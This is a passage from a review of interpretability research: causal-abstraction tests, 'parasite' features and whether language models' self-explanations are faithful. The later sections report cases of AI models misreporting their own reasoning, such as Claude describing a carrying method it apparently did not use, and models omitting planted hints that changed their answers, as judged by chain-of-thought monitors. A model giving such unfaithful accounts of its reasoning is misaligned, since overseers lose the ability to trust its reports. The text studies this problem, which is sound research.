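Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some in the null space of later layers, so a faithful direction will often have a null-space part too. They also consider a 4.2% success rate so low, for a model that gets 91.6% of the answers right, that they treat it as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components contribute to the same signal in GPT-2, so one of them can matter without changing many answers alone.

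Wu and colleagues also apply the null-space test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is faithful. With the unit's null-space part removed, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the unit. But the 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, gives the full 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because the network has only one output and both remaining vectors point the same way. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

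The general point about geometry still holds, and a null-space part is not enough to show that a direction is illusory. The comparison with the whole layer is stronger evidence. Still, the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap could change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this possibility but find it implausible, because similar directions seem likely to exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

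### A gender neuron that seems to control verbs

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe false features that need no null space. They first imagine adding one neuron to a middle layer of an English language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". The neuron's value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's behavior.

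The test can also support an absurd hypothesis, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The model never writes this, but an alignment map can combine the inert neuron with the direction that controls verb number. A swap from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then converts the difference in gender into a change in number, and the model continues with "are". The swap succeeds even though the model has no causal path from gender to the verb.

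A parasite feature joins two directions in this way. The discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, such as masculine and feminine subjects. The steering direction changes the output when a researcher pushes the activation far enough along it. In its normal operation the model uses the two independently, if it uses the first at all. For a linear alignment map, swapping one coordinate has the form

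$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction that the swap reads and $w$ is the direction along which it writes. In a rotation these are the same vector. A general linear map allows them to differ, so it can read gender and write mostly verb number.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the verb is singular when the activation's value along the steering direction is below −1 and plural when it is above +1, and that every sentence starts at −2. Suppose also that gender values range from −1.2 to −0.8 for men and from 0.8 to 1.2 for women, and that a swap changes the value along the steering direction by 2 for each unit of gender difference. A swap from a woman to a man has a gender difference of at least 1.6, so it raises the value by at least 3.2, to +1.2 or higher, and the verb becomes plural. A swap between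 two men has a difference of at most 0.4, so it changes the value by at most 0.8 and the verb stays singular. The verb also stays singular in a swap between two women. The absurd hypothesis predicts a plural verb for that swap, so it fails there, but it fits every swap between a man and a woman.

Sutter and colleagues prove that this works in general. Suppose one direction separates the inputs into groups by some feature, and another direction, not parallel to the first, steers the output. If the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each group, some invertible linear map makes swaps between groups change the output as if the feature controlled it, while swaps within a group leave the output unchanged. This holds whether or not the network connects the two directions. With this map, a network whose ordinary answers match the algorithm passes every swap. A similar theorem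 holds for rotations under stricter conditions. If the two directions are perpendicular and the inputs differ only in gender, a rotation can change the steering value by at most half the inputs' difference along the separating direction.

In practice, the researchers needed only a small addition to a rotation. They rotated the activation and then applied a general linear map to just two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1b, an ordinary model without an artificial neuron, this produced a strong effect of the subject's gender on the number of the verb. They also moved prompts to many points in the plane of those two coordinates and recorded the output at each one. The direction that separated men from women was perpendicular to the one that changed the verb. For genuine subject-verb agreement, where singular subjects take singular verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching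 verbs.

### The carry-one test

The gender parasite is harmless because nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. However, the hypothesis that a model carries when it adds is plausible, and it appears in a standard interpretability benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions. According to the hypothesis, it adds the final digits, records whether their sum exceeds 9, and if so adds one to the tens digit. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 does not. Replacing the carry recorded for 27 + 64 with the one recorded for 18 + 11 should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81.

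Rotations had failed to find such a variable. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace at layer 20 where the swaps worked well. But this subspace looked like the one for gender and verbs, in that one direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10.

They then removed the subspace and let the model continue. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13, so the subspace may matter slightly more than a random one. But 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, so if Llama depended on this subspace for information about the carry, removing it should have lowered accuracy by far more than 0.3 percentage points. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair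 by later layers could hide some of the damage.

Another check weakens the evidence at least as much. The researchers trained the same kind of map to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, depending on whether there was a carry. No sensible method of addition adds 7 because of a carry, but the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the map found the variable Llama uses. Llama may still store a carry elsewhere or in a form that no linear map can isolate.

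Sutter and colleagues have no exact definition of when two directions are causally independent, which is a weakness of the account. They consider it sufficient if either the concepts are unrelated in the training data or moving along one direction does not affect the boundary at which the other changes the output. Gender and verb number are easy to judge because they are unrelated. A carry and a change of 10 are closely related, so the judgment in that case depends on the geometry, the removal test and the absurd alternatives.

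### Ways to narrow the candidates

The simplest remedy is to restrict the alignment map. This rules out lookup tables, but parasites can still occur with linear maps and sometimes with rotations. Any restriction also assumes something about how the network stores information. Reporting how flexible the map had to be helps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, which is better evidence than a perfect score from a very flexible map.

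Removing the proposed variable tests whether the model needs it, and this test exposed the problem with the carry. It works only when removal could make some behaviour worse, so it could not be used for gender and verb number, because the model never made verbs depend on gender. It can also lead us to reject a real variable if the network keeps a second copy.

New kinds of data can expose a map that has memorised its training examples, as the unfamiliar names did for Pythia. They do not reliably expose a parasite, because a parasite generalises whenever its two directions do. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make a review's sentiment depend on whether it was about food or entertainment, regardless of whether the adjectives were positive. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives it had never seen. Fitting a deliberately absurd algorithm with the same map, such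 as adding 7 for a carry, tests more directly whether the map is too flexible.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not always settle which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Another approach, causal representation learning, is to work out in advance which variables the data can determine. Researchers usually assume that hidden variables, such as a text's topic and sentiment, produce the observations through an unknown function. They aim to recover these variables up to their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues note that this is impossible without further structure and typically requires data in which different variables have changed.

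Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, shows why even linear features are ambiguous. Write an activation as $x = Wa$, where the columns of $W$ are feature directions and $a$ lists how strongly each feature is active. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$x = Wa = (WR)(R^{-1}a)$$

so a different set of features describes the same activation equally well. Sparse autoencoders choose among these descriptions by preferring ones with few active features. For instance, if one text has strengths (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), rotating the features by 45° makes both features active in both texts, so the original description is sparser. But whether the network's own variables are sparse is an assumption, and sparsity alone doesn't prove it.

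When its assumptions hold, causal representation learning can identify which variables the activations contain, but not which of them the network uses. In the thought experiment, a perfect method would recover the inert gender neuron because it encodes gender. The method addresses the ambiguity in what a swap reads, but researchers still need other evidence about what the network does with that information.

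### Does non-uniqueness defeat causal explanation?

These results suggest a general argument against causal explanations of networks:

1. A causal explanation claims that the network produces a behaviour in one particular way.
2. If two explanations are incompatible, at most one of them is true.
3. Incompatible explanations of the same behaviour pass the available tests.
4. Passing a test gives no reason to prefer an explanation over a rival that passes equally well.
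5. Researchers therefore have no good reason to believe any particular explanation that passes.

One reply to the argument is that the rival explanations are compatible. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that the same computation has correct descriptions at several levels of detail. For example, we might describe a program that trains a network as running stochastic gradient descent, a general method for adjusting weights, as running Adam, a version with its own rule for the size of each adjustment, or as running Adam with a certain learning rate. All three descriptions are true, because the more general ones only leave out detail.

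This reply works against a careless version of the third premise, but not against the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, and "A or B, but not both" is not a less detailed version of "A without B, or B without A".

Geiger and colleagues also describe how two accounts can differ at the same level of detail. Consider a circuit that takes two pairs of inputs and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose it stores whether the first pair matches and computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, with no separate variable for whether the second pair matches. The second pair matches exactly when the stored value for the first pair agrees with the final answer. If we use whether they agree as a variable in place of the final answer, we get a description in which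 the circuit checks each pair and then compares the results.

Both descriptions predict the circuit's behavior correctly, but different changes count as simple interventions in each. Setting "the second pair matches" to "yes" in the new description means changing the original circuit so that its stored answer copies the result for the first pair. The two descriptions are compatible if researchers allow such changes, but the new one does not fit the circuit if they allow only setting a stored value to a constant.

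Allowing every possible redescription would make the third premise harmless, but it would also make explanation trivial. Philosophers met this problem long before the theorem about alignment maps. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects their states. Critics showed that, by this definition, almost any system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This is reasonable guidance, but it does not yet give a rule for choosing between two mappings that generalise equally well.

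The fourth premise is true of a single test, but researchers can use several. For example, a lookup table passes swaps on familiar names but fails on new ones. The supposed carry passed the swaps, but removing it did almost no damage. So the conclusion follows only if incompatible explanations fit all the evidence researchers can collect, and the XOR study did not test this.

Some would say that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants an explanation only for prediction and control could use either. This defence does not cover parasites, because they make wrong predictions about what happens when the supposed variable is missing.

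The argument does defeat the claim that a network uses *the* algorithm a researcher has found when the only evidence is a high score on one test. A more modest claim can survive if all the remaining candidates agree on it. For example, the two algorithms that fitted Alpaca best in the price-tag experiment both include a comparison with the lower limit. Alpaca therefore makes this comparison if it uses either of them, but it could be using an untested algorithm that doesn't.

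## A model's own explanation and a faithful one

The explanations discussed so far came from researchers, who proposed a circuit or an algorithm and tested it on the network. A language model can also write a self-explanation, which is any text in which it states reasons for its own output, before or after giving that output. Self-explanations are easy to produce and read, but nobody can tell from the text alone whether they are true of the model.

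### Convincing and true

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For example, an extra component trained to imitate explanations that people wrote would probably produce plausible ones, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model made it.

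An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers whose highlights looked sensible, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human ratings and users' success from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude comparison with correct answers supplied by people, because researchers need to explain a model's mistakes too.

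Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. They left measuring the degree of faithfulness to later work. This is difficult partly because omissions differ in importance. In an account of a loan refusal, leaving out the applicant's race is much worse than leaving out a rounding step.

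### Behaviour and computation

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it names the features of the prompt that change the output. It is internally faithful if it matches the computation inside the network that produced the output.

Suppose a user asks which currency people use in Lyon. The model answers "the euro" and explains that Lyon is in France and France uses the euro. As the explanation implies, replacing Lyon with Osaka in the question changes the answer to "the yen", and replacing it with Marseille changes nothing. But if the network has memorised a currency for each city and never uses a representation of the country, the explanation is internally false, even though it is behaviourally faithful on these questions. A researcher could show this by replacing the network's representation of France with its representation of Japan. If the explanation described the computation, the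 answer would change to "the yen", but in this network it stays "the euro".

A prompt stating that France has just adopted the dollar might also expose the memorised list. Behavioural faithfulness therefore depends on which prompts count.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". An explanation that mentions Texas would be internally faithful but incomplete, because the researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

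The kind of faithfulness that matters depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a bank's model would have treated an applicant of another race differently needs only a behaviourally faithful answer. Internal faithfulness matters more for predicting what the model will do on prompts unlike any already tried.

### What each kind of self-explanation has to match

| Kind | Example | What it has to match |
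|---|---|---|
| Reasons given after the answer | "The text is negative because of the word 'hate'." | The prompt features or internal steps that produced the answer already given |
| Reasoning written before the answer | "The sides are 5, 12 and 13, so the perimeter is 30." | The steps and other influences on which the answer depends |
| A statement of what would alter the answer | "With 'love' instead of 'hate', I would have said 'positive'." | The model's answer to the altered prompt |

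A model's statements about how it would respond to an altered prompt are the easiest to check, because a researcher can run that prompt. They don't describe the network's internals. An evaluation described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses only such statements and does not treat open-ended explanations of causes as ground truth.

Some reasons given after the answer can be checked in a similar way. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked models to name the most important word in a text they had just classified, then blanked out that word and asked for the classification again in a new session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. This tests only behavioural faithfulness, and it can reject a true explanation if another word in the text would have been enough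 for the same answer.

Reasoning written before the answer can be a cause of it, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the reasoning. For such reasoning to be faithful, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require that replacing any step with its negation would change the answer, and that the reasoning disclose every critical influence. In their example, a prompt about a triangle contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 is 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, a reader will wrongly attribute the error to the model's arithmetic.

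Barez and colleagues also require sound reasoning, and they call all their criteria "jointly necessary". But they concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. They are right to concede this, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the mistakes.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then asked how it got that. Its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method children learn at school.

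The attribution graph for this sum showed two paths running in parallel:

- The approximate-size path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
- The last-digit path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concluded that the sum ended in 5. It used a memorised table of one-digit sums.

Together the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Neither path includes a carrying step. The researchers found the same set of features whether they gave the model the bare sum or traced its answer in the conversation, so the conversational setting had not made the model switch to the school method.

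An experiment in another setting supports the last-digit path. When the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. The same feature for last digits 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The evidence that these paths exist is better than the evidence that the model did not carry a digit, because a carry could be hidden in the graph's error terms or in the parts that the researchers pruned. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The case shows that a model can answer correctly and then describe a different method from the one it apparently used, but not how often this happens.

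Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for different digit positions and reports that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. Claude's reply might describe a model of that kind more accurately. But other signals are easy to mistake for a carry. In *MIB* (2025), a search in a Llama model seemed to find a carry signal in the middle layers. The activation probably represented the tens digit of the answer, which always changed with the carry in the test pairs.

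### Whether the reply was wrong

One could object that the researchers asked for a method and got a correct one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want a justification, not a trace of the mechanism. It adds that people cannot observe their own brain mechanisms either when they explain themselves. On this view, Claude's reply was good because anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95.

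This is a fair defence of the reply as a justification, but it doesn't make the reply internally faithful. The model wrote that it had "carried the 1", which is a claim about what it did. If it had written that one *can* get 95 by carrying, there would be nothing to correct.

It is also hard to show from the model's answers alone that the reply is wrong. The school method and the two paths give the same sum, and they can even produce the same mistake. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a sign that a model lost a carry. Losing the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85. An approximate-size path that came out near 88 instead of 92 would also lead to 85, the closest number ending in 5.

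Barez and colleagues classify the case as a failure of completeness and call explanations of this kind "lossy, not false", because they leave out the memorised shortcuts. This seems too generous to the reply. The graph shows the model combining 6 with 9, which matches the reply's claim about the ones digits, but nothing in the graph matches its claim about carrying. If the graph is right, the reply is partly true and partly false, which fits the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

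An explanation can contribute to a model's answer if the model writes it before answering. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes written reasoning on four-digit and six-digit sums, with lines such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". The model can use such a line to work out the next digits. Claude wrote its sentence about carrying after it had answered 95, so the sentence could not have contributed to that answer.

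### The comparison with people

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because models learn to explain by imitating the explanations in their training text, whereas their circuits for addition develop because they produce correct sums. Writers on language models often compare such explanations with a classic finding about people.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned its position, and when an interviewer suggested that position had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

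Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging which causes would be plausible. In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel with or without certain descriptive passages. The passages had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, but most of those who had read them thought they did. Students who had not read them predicted almost the same effects. Both groups could therefore have been using the same theory about how stories affect readers. People who rely on such a theory report the real cause correctly when it is also an obvious one.

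*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this finding to language models, whose explanations may be coherent but unconnected to the causes of their output. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between a model's internal states and what it reports about them. By that standard, a model that correctly explains that it carried digits in an addition is not introspecting if it would have given the same explanation whatever method it used.

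The comparison suggests what might happen in models, but results about shoppers are not evidence about networks. The human evidence is also open to dispute. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies do not show that people can never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Someone could fail to notice that position influenced their choice and still correctly describe how they compared the stockings. In this report's terms, the stockings example raises doubts about behavioural faithfulness and the sum example about internal faithfulness.

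### Unfaithful by default

Several researchers argue that readers should distrust self-explanations even before testing them. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, give reasons that fit the following argument:

1. Training rewards text that people find convincing, whether or not it is true of the model.
2. A separate computation produces the explanation, without access to the one that produced the answer.
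3. Asking for reasons can change the decision that the model is supposed to explain.
4. A self-explanation is therefore unfaithful by default.

On the first premise, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that developers optimise models to be coherent and helpful, and that models tend to agree with their users. But rewarding convincing text does not penalise true explanations, and the real reason is often the most convincing one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence only of behavioural faithfulness, by showing that self-explanations from 18 models helped other models predict the explaining models' answers to related questions. Its analysis of Olmo 3, a model with published training checkpoints, suggests that this faithfulness may increase during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

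The second premise is too strong a claim about transformers. While a model writes its explanation, its attention heads can draw on vectors computed at earlier token positions, including the position from which it produced the answer. Information about the earlier computation may therefore be available, though the model need not use it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can learn to describe some of their internals but do not always have this ability without training.

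There is good evidence for the third premise when the model gives its reasons before its answer. In a replication of an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices. But a request made after the answer cannot change it. An explanation that altered the decision may also still be faithful to the decision the model made, even if it is a poor guide to what the model would have done without being asked.

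The second and third premises mostly apply to different kinds of self-explanation. Reasons given after an answer come from a later computation and don't change the answer. Reasoning written beforehand can change the answer because it is part of the computation that produces it. An argument that combines the two premises makes each kind of self-explanation look worse than it is.

"Unfaithful by default" can mean that most self-explanations are false, or that nobody should rely on one without evidence that it is faithful. The premises support only the second, weaker claim. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to every method of explanation, and to models that their designers call inherently interpretable.

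### Whether existing tests are suitable

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests edit the prompt and check whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified three assumptions behind earlier tests, and the position paper disputes all of them for language models:

- **Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, and vice versa.** But one model can give different answers and explanations when a user runs the same prompt twice.
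- **A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.** But deleting a comma can change a language model's answer.
- **Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.** But a model may keep predicting a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one, because it relies on what it learned in training.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add that edited text can be unnatural enough to make a model refuse, or can contain patterns that the model exploits.

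These are good reasons to design tests carefully, but testing a particular explanation does not require all three assumptions. If a model's explanation cites "hate" as the deciding word, a researcher can delete that word, delete other words for comparison, and run each version many times. The repetition accounts for randomness, and the comparison shows how sensitive the model is to edits in general. If the answer stays the same after every cited word is removed, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves regard this as possible evidence that the explanation is unfaithful.

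They propose judging self-explanations also by whether they help people make decisions, but insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. That condition is stricter than some of their proposed uses require. A doctor can check a model's reasons for a diagnosis against the patient's symptoms without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. An auditor investigating whether the model relied on the patient's race cannot rely on such a check, because a sound medical argument for the diagnosis would not show that race had no influence.

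## Testing explanations by changing the prompt

An auditor who suspects that a patient's race influenced a model's diagnosis can change the race in the prompt and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, race made a difference, and a behaviourally faithful explanation should have mentioned it. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can run this test, since it needs no access to the network's internals. The difficult parts are choosing the edits and deciding what counts as agreement between the explanation and the result.

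### Influence and mention

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the comparison with an invented question. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. It answers "to be helpful", but adding the word "secretly" before "stayed late" changes its answer to "to take credit". Since that word is the only difference between the prompts, a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

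Let $I = 1$ if an edit changes the answer and $I = 0$ if it does not. Let $M = 1$ if the explanation mentions the edited feature and $M = 0$ otherwise. The explanation agrees with the behaviour when $I = M$. Suppose a researcher tries 100 edits and gets these invented results:

| | Edit mentioned | Edit not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 12 | 8 |
| Answer unchanged | 8 | 72 |

Some tests use only the first row. Here the explanations mention 12 of the 20 edits that mattered, a recall of 60%. But a model could reach 100% by mentioning everything in the prompt, so it's better to count the second row as well. The explanations correctly leave out 72 of the 80 edits that made no difference, a specificity of 90%. Researchers combine the two rows in different ways:

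$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{0.60 \times 0.90} \approx 0.73, \qquad \phi = \frac{12 \cdot 72 - 8 \cdot 8}{\sqrt{20 \cdot 80 \cdot 20 \cdot 80}} = 0.50$$

The second measure is the correlation between influence and mention. A model that always mentions the edit, or never does, scores zero on both.

To keep randomness in the answers from distorting the comparison, some researchers always take the most probable token. Others run each version of the prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears.

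### Planted hints

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful reasoning with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 were then more likely to answer "(A)" to the real question. Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The written reasoning used evidence selectively to support the biased answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

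Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length before answering (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and counted only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

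More recent models have the same problem. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether the answer would have been different without the hint. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor identified only 12% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Size alone didn't help either, since Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both had a G-mean of 35% on exam questions with hints.

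Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less useful as models improve. The tests need hints that change a model's answers, and hints change the answers of more capable models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. This had not yet happened with gpt-oss-120b, whose answers to exam questions changed 35% of the time with one set of hints and 16% with another. A more basic limitation is that a hint is an improper reason for an answer. A model may conceal that it copied from an answer key and still describe its ordinary reasons accurately, so a low score on a hint test doesn't show that the model's explanations are generally unfaithful.

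### Changing one concept at a time

Researchers can also test the ordinary reasons that models give by changing the content of a question. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues had a second model identify the concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or a symptom, and rewrite the question with one of them changed. They then compared each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations presented it as important. Suppose changing a job applicant's gender alters 30% of a model's decisions and changing their experience alters 10%, but the explanations nearly always cite experience and never gender. The comparison would then show that the explanations are unfaithful and that they leave out the influence of gender.

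Mayne and colleagues report that Matton and colleagues found explanations less faithful on ethical questions, and that larger models did worse. They also criticise the method for changing only one concept at a time, which can miss concepts that affect the answer only in combination. For example, a model might predict heart disease only for patients who are over 60 and have chest pain. For a younger patient without pain, changing either feature alone leaves the prediction the same, so both would look irrelevant.

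Rewriting one concept can also produce an impossible case. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. A model's answer about such a record may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

### Predicting the model's answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. Their test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's answers to altered prompts. For each pair, the model under test answers a question about the first record and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and the second record. It then predicts the tested model's answer about the second record, once without the explanation and once with it.

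The prediction without the explanation is an important baseline. Similar questions often have the same answer, so a predictor can do fairly well by assuming that nothing will change. The measure, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

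If accuracy is 0.70 without the explanations and 0.79 with them, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative value means the explanations lowered accuracy. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, although it corrects only a third as many mistakes. When the baseline is this high, a small random change in accuracy can change the score a lot.

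The experiment covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The NSG averaged 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

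Some of the shortfall is due to the model rather than the explanations, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so this variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

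To test whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, whoever wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, which is disputed. But the replacements retained roughly 90% of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from any competent model's explanation of why someone might give that answer.

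Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. The men died both times, so a preference for saving the women would fit both choices, while the stated principle fits only the first. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so the switch might be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

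In the data on income, explanations were more often highly misleading when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person's sex, race or age was different. Models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features. These results don't support the idea that misleading explanations mostly hide social bias.

These results are averages over short questions with two possible answers, and the models had no obvious reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues caution that averages may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also say they do not know how faithfulness in this setting relates to faithfulness in a model that tries to hide its reasoning.

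### Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

Hints and medical records both confine a test to questions that researchers have chosen in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in real conversations between users and chatbots. Their pipeline, called CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, collecting 30 responses to each.
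2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent investigate with 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation concerned a short program containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number $u$, at least 0 and less than 1, by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second:

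$$\text{randomNum}(10, 2) = \lfloor 10u \rfloor + 2$$

The result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B described it as a number from 2 to 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The agent concluded that the parameter names had caused the error.

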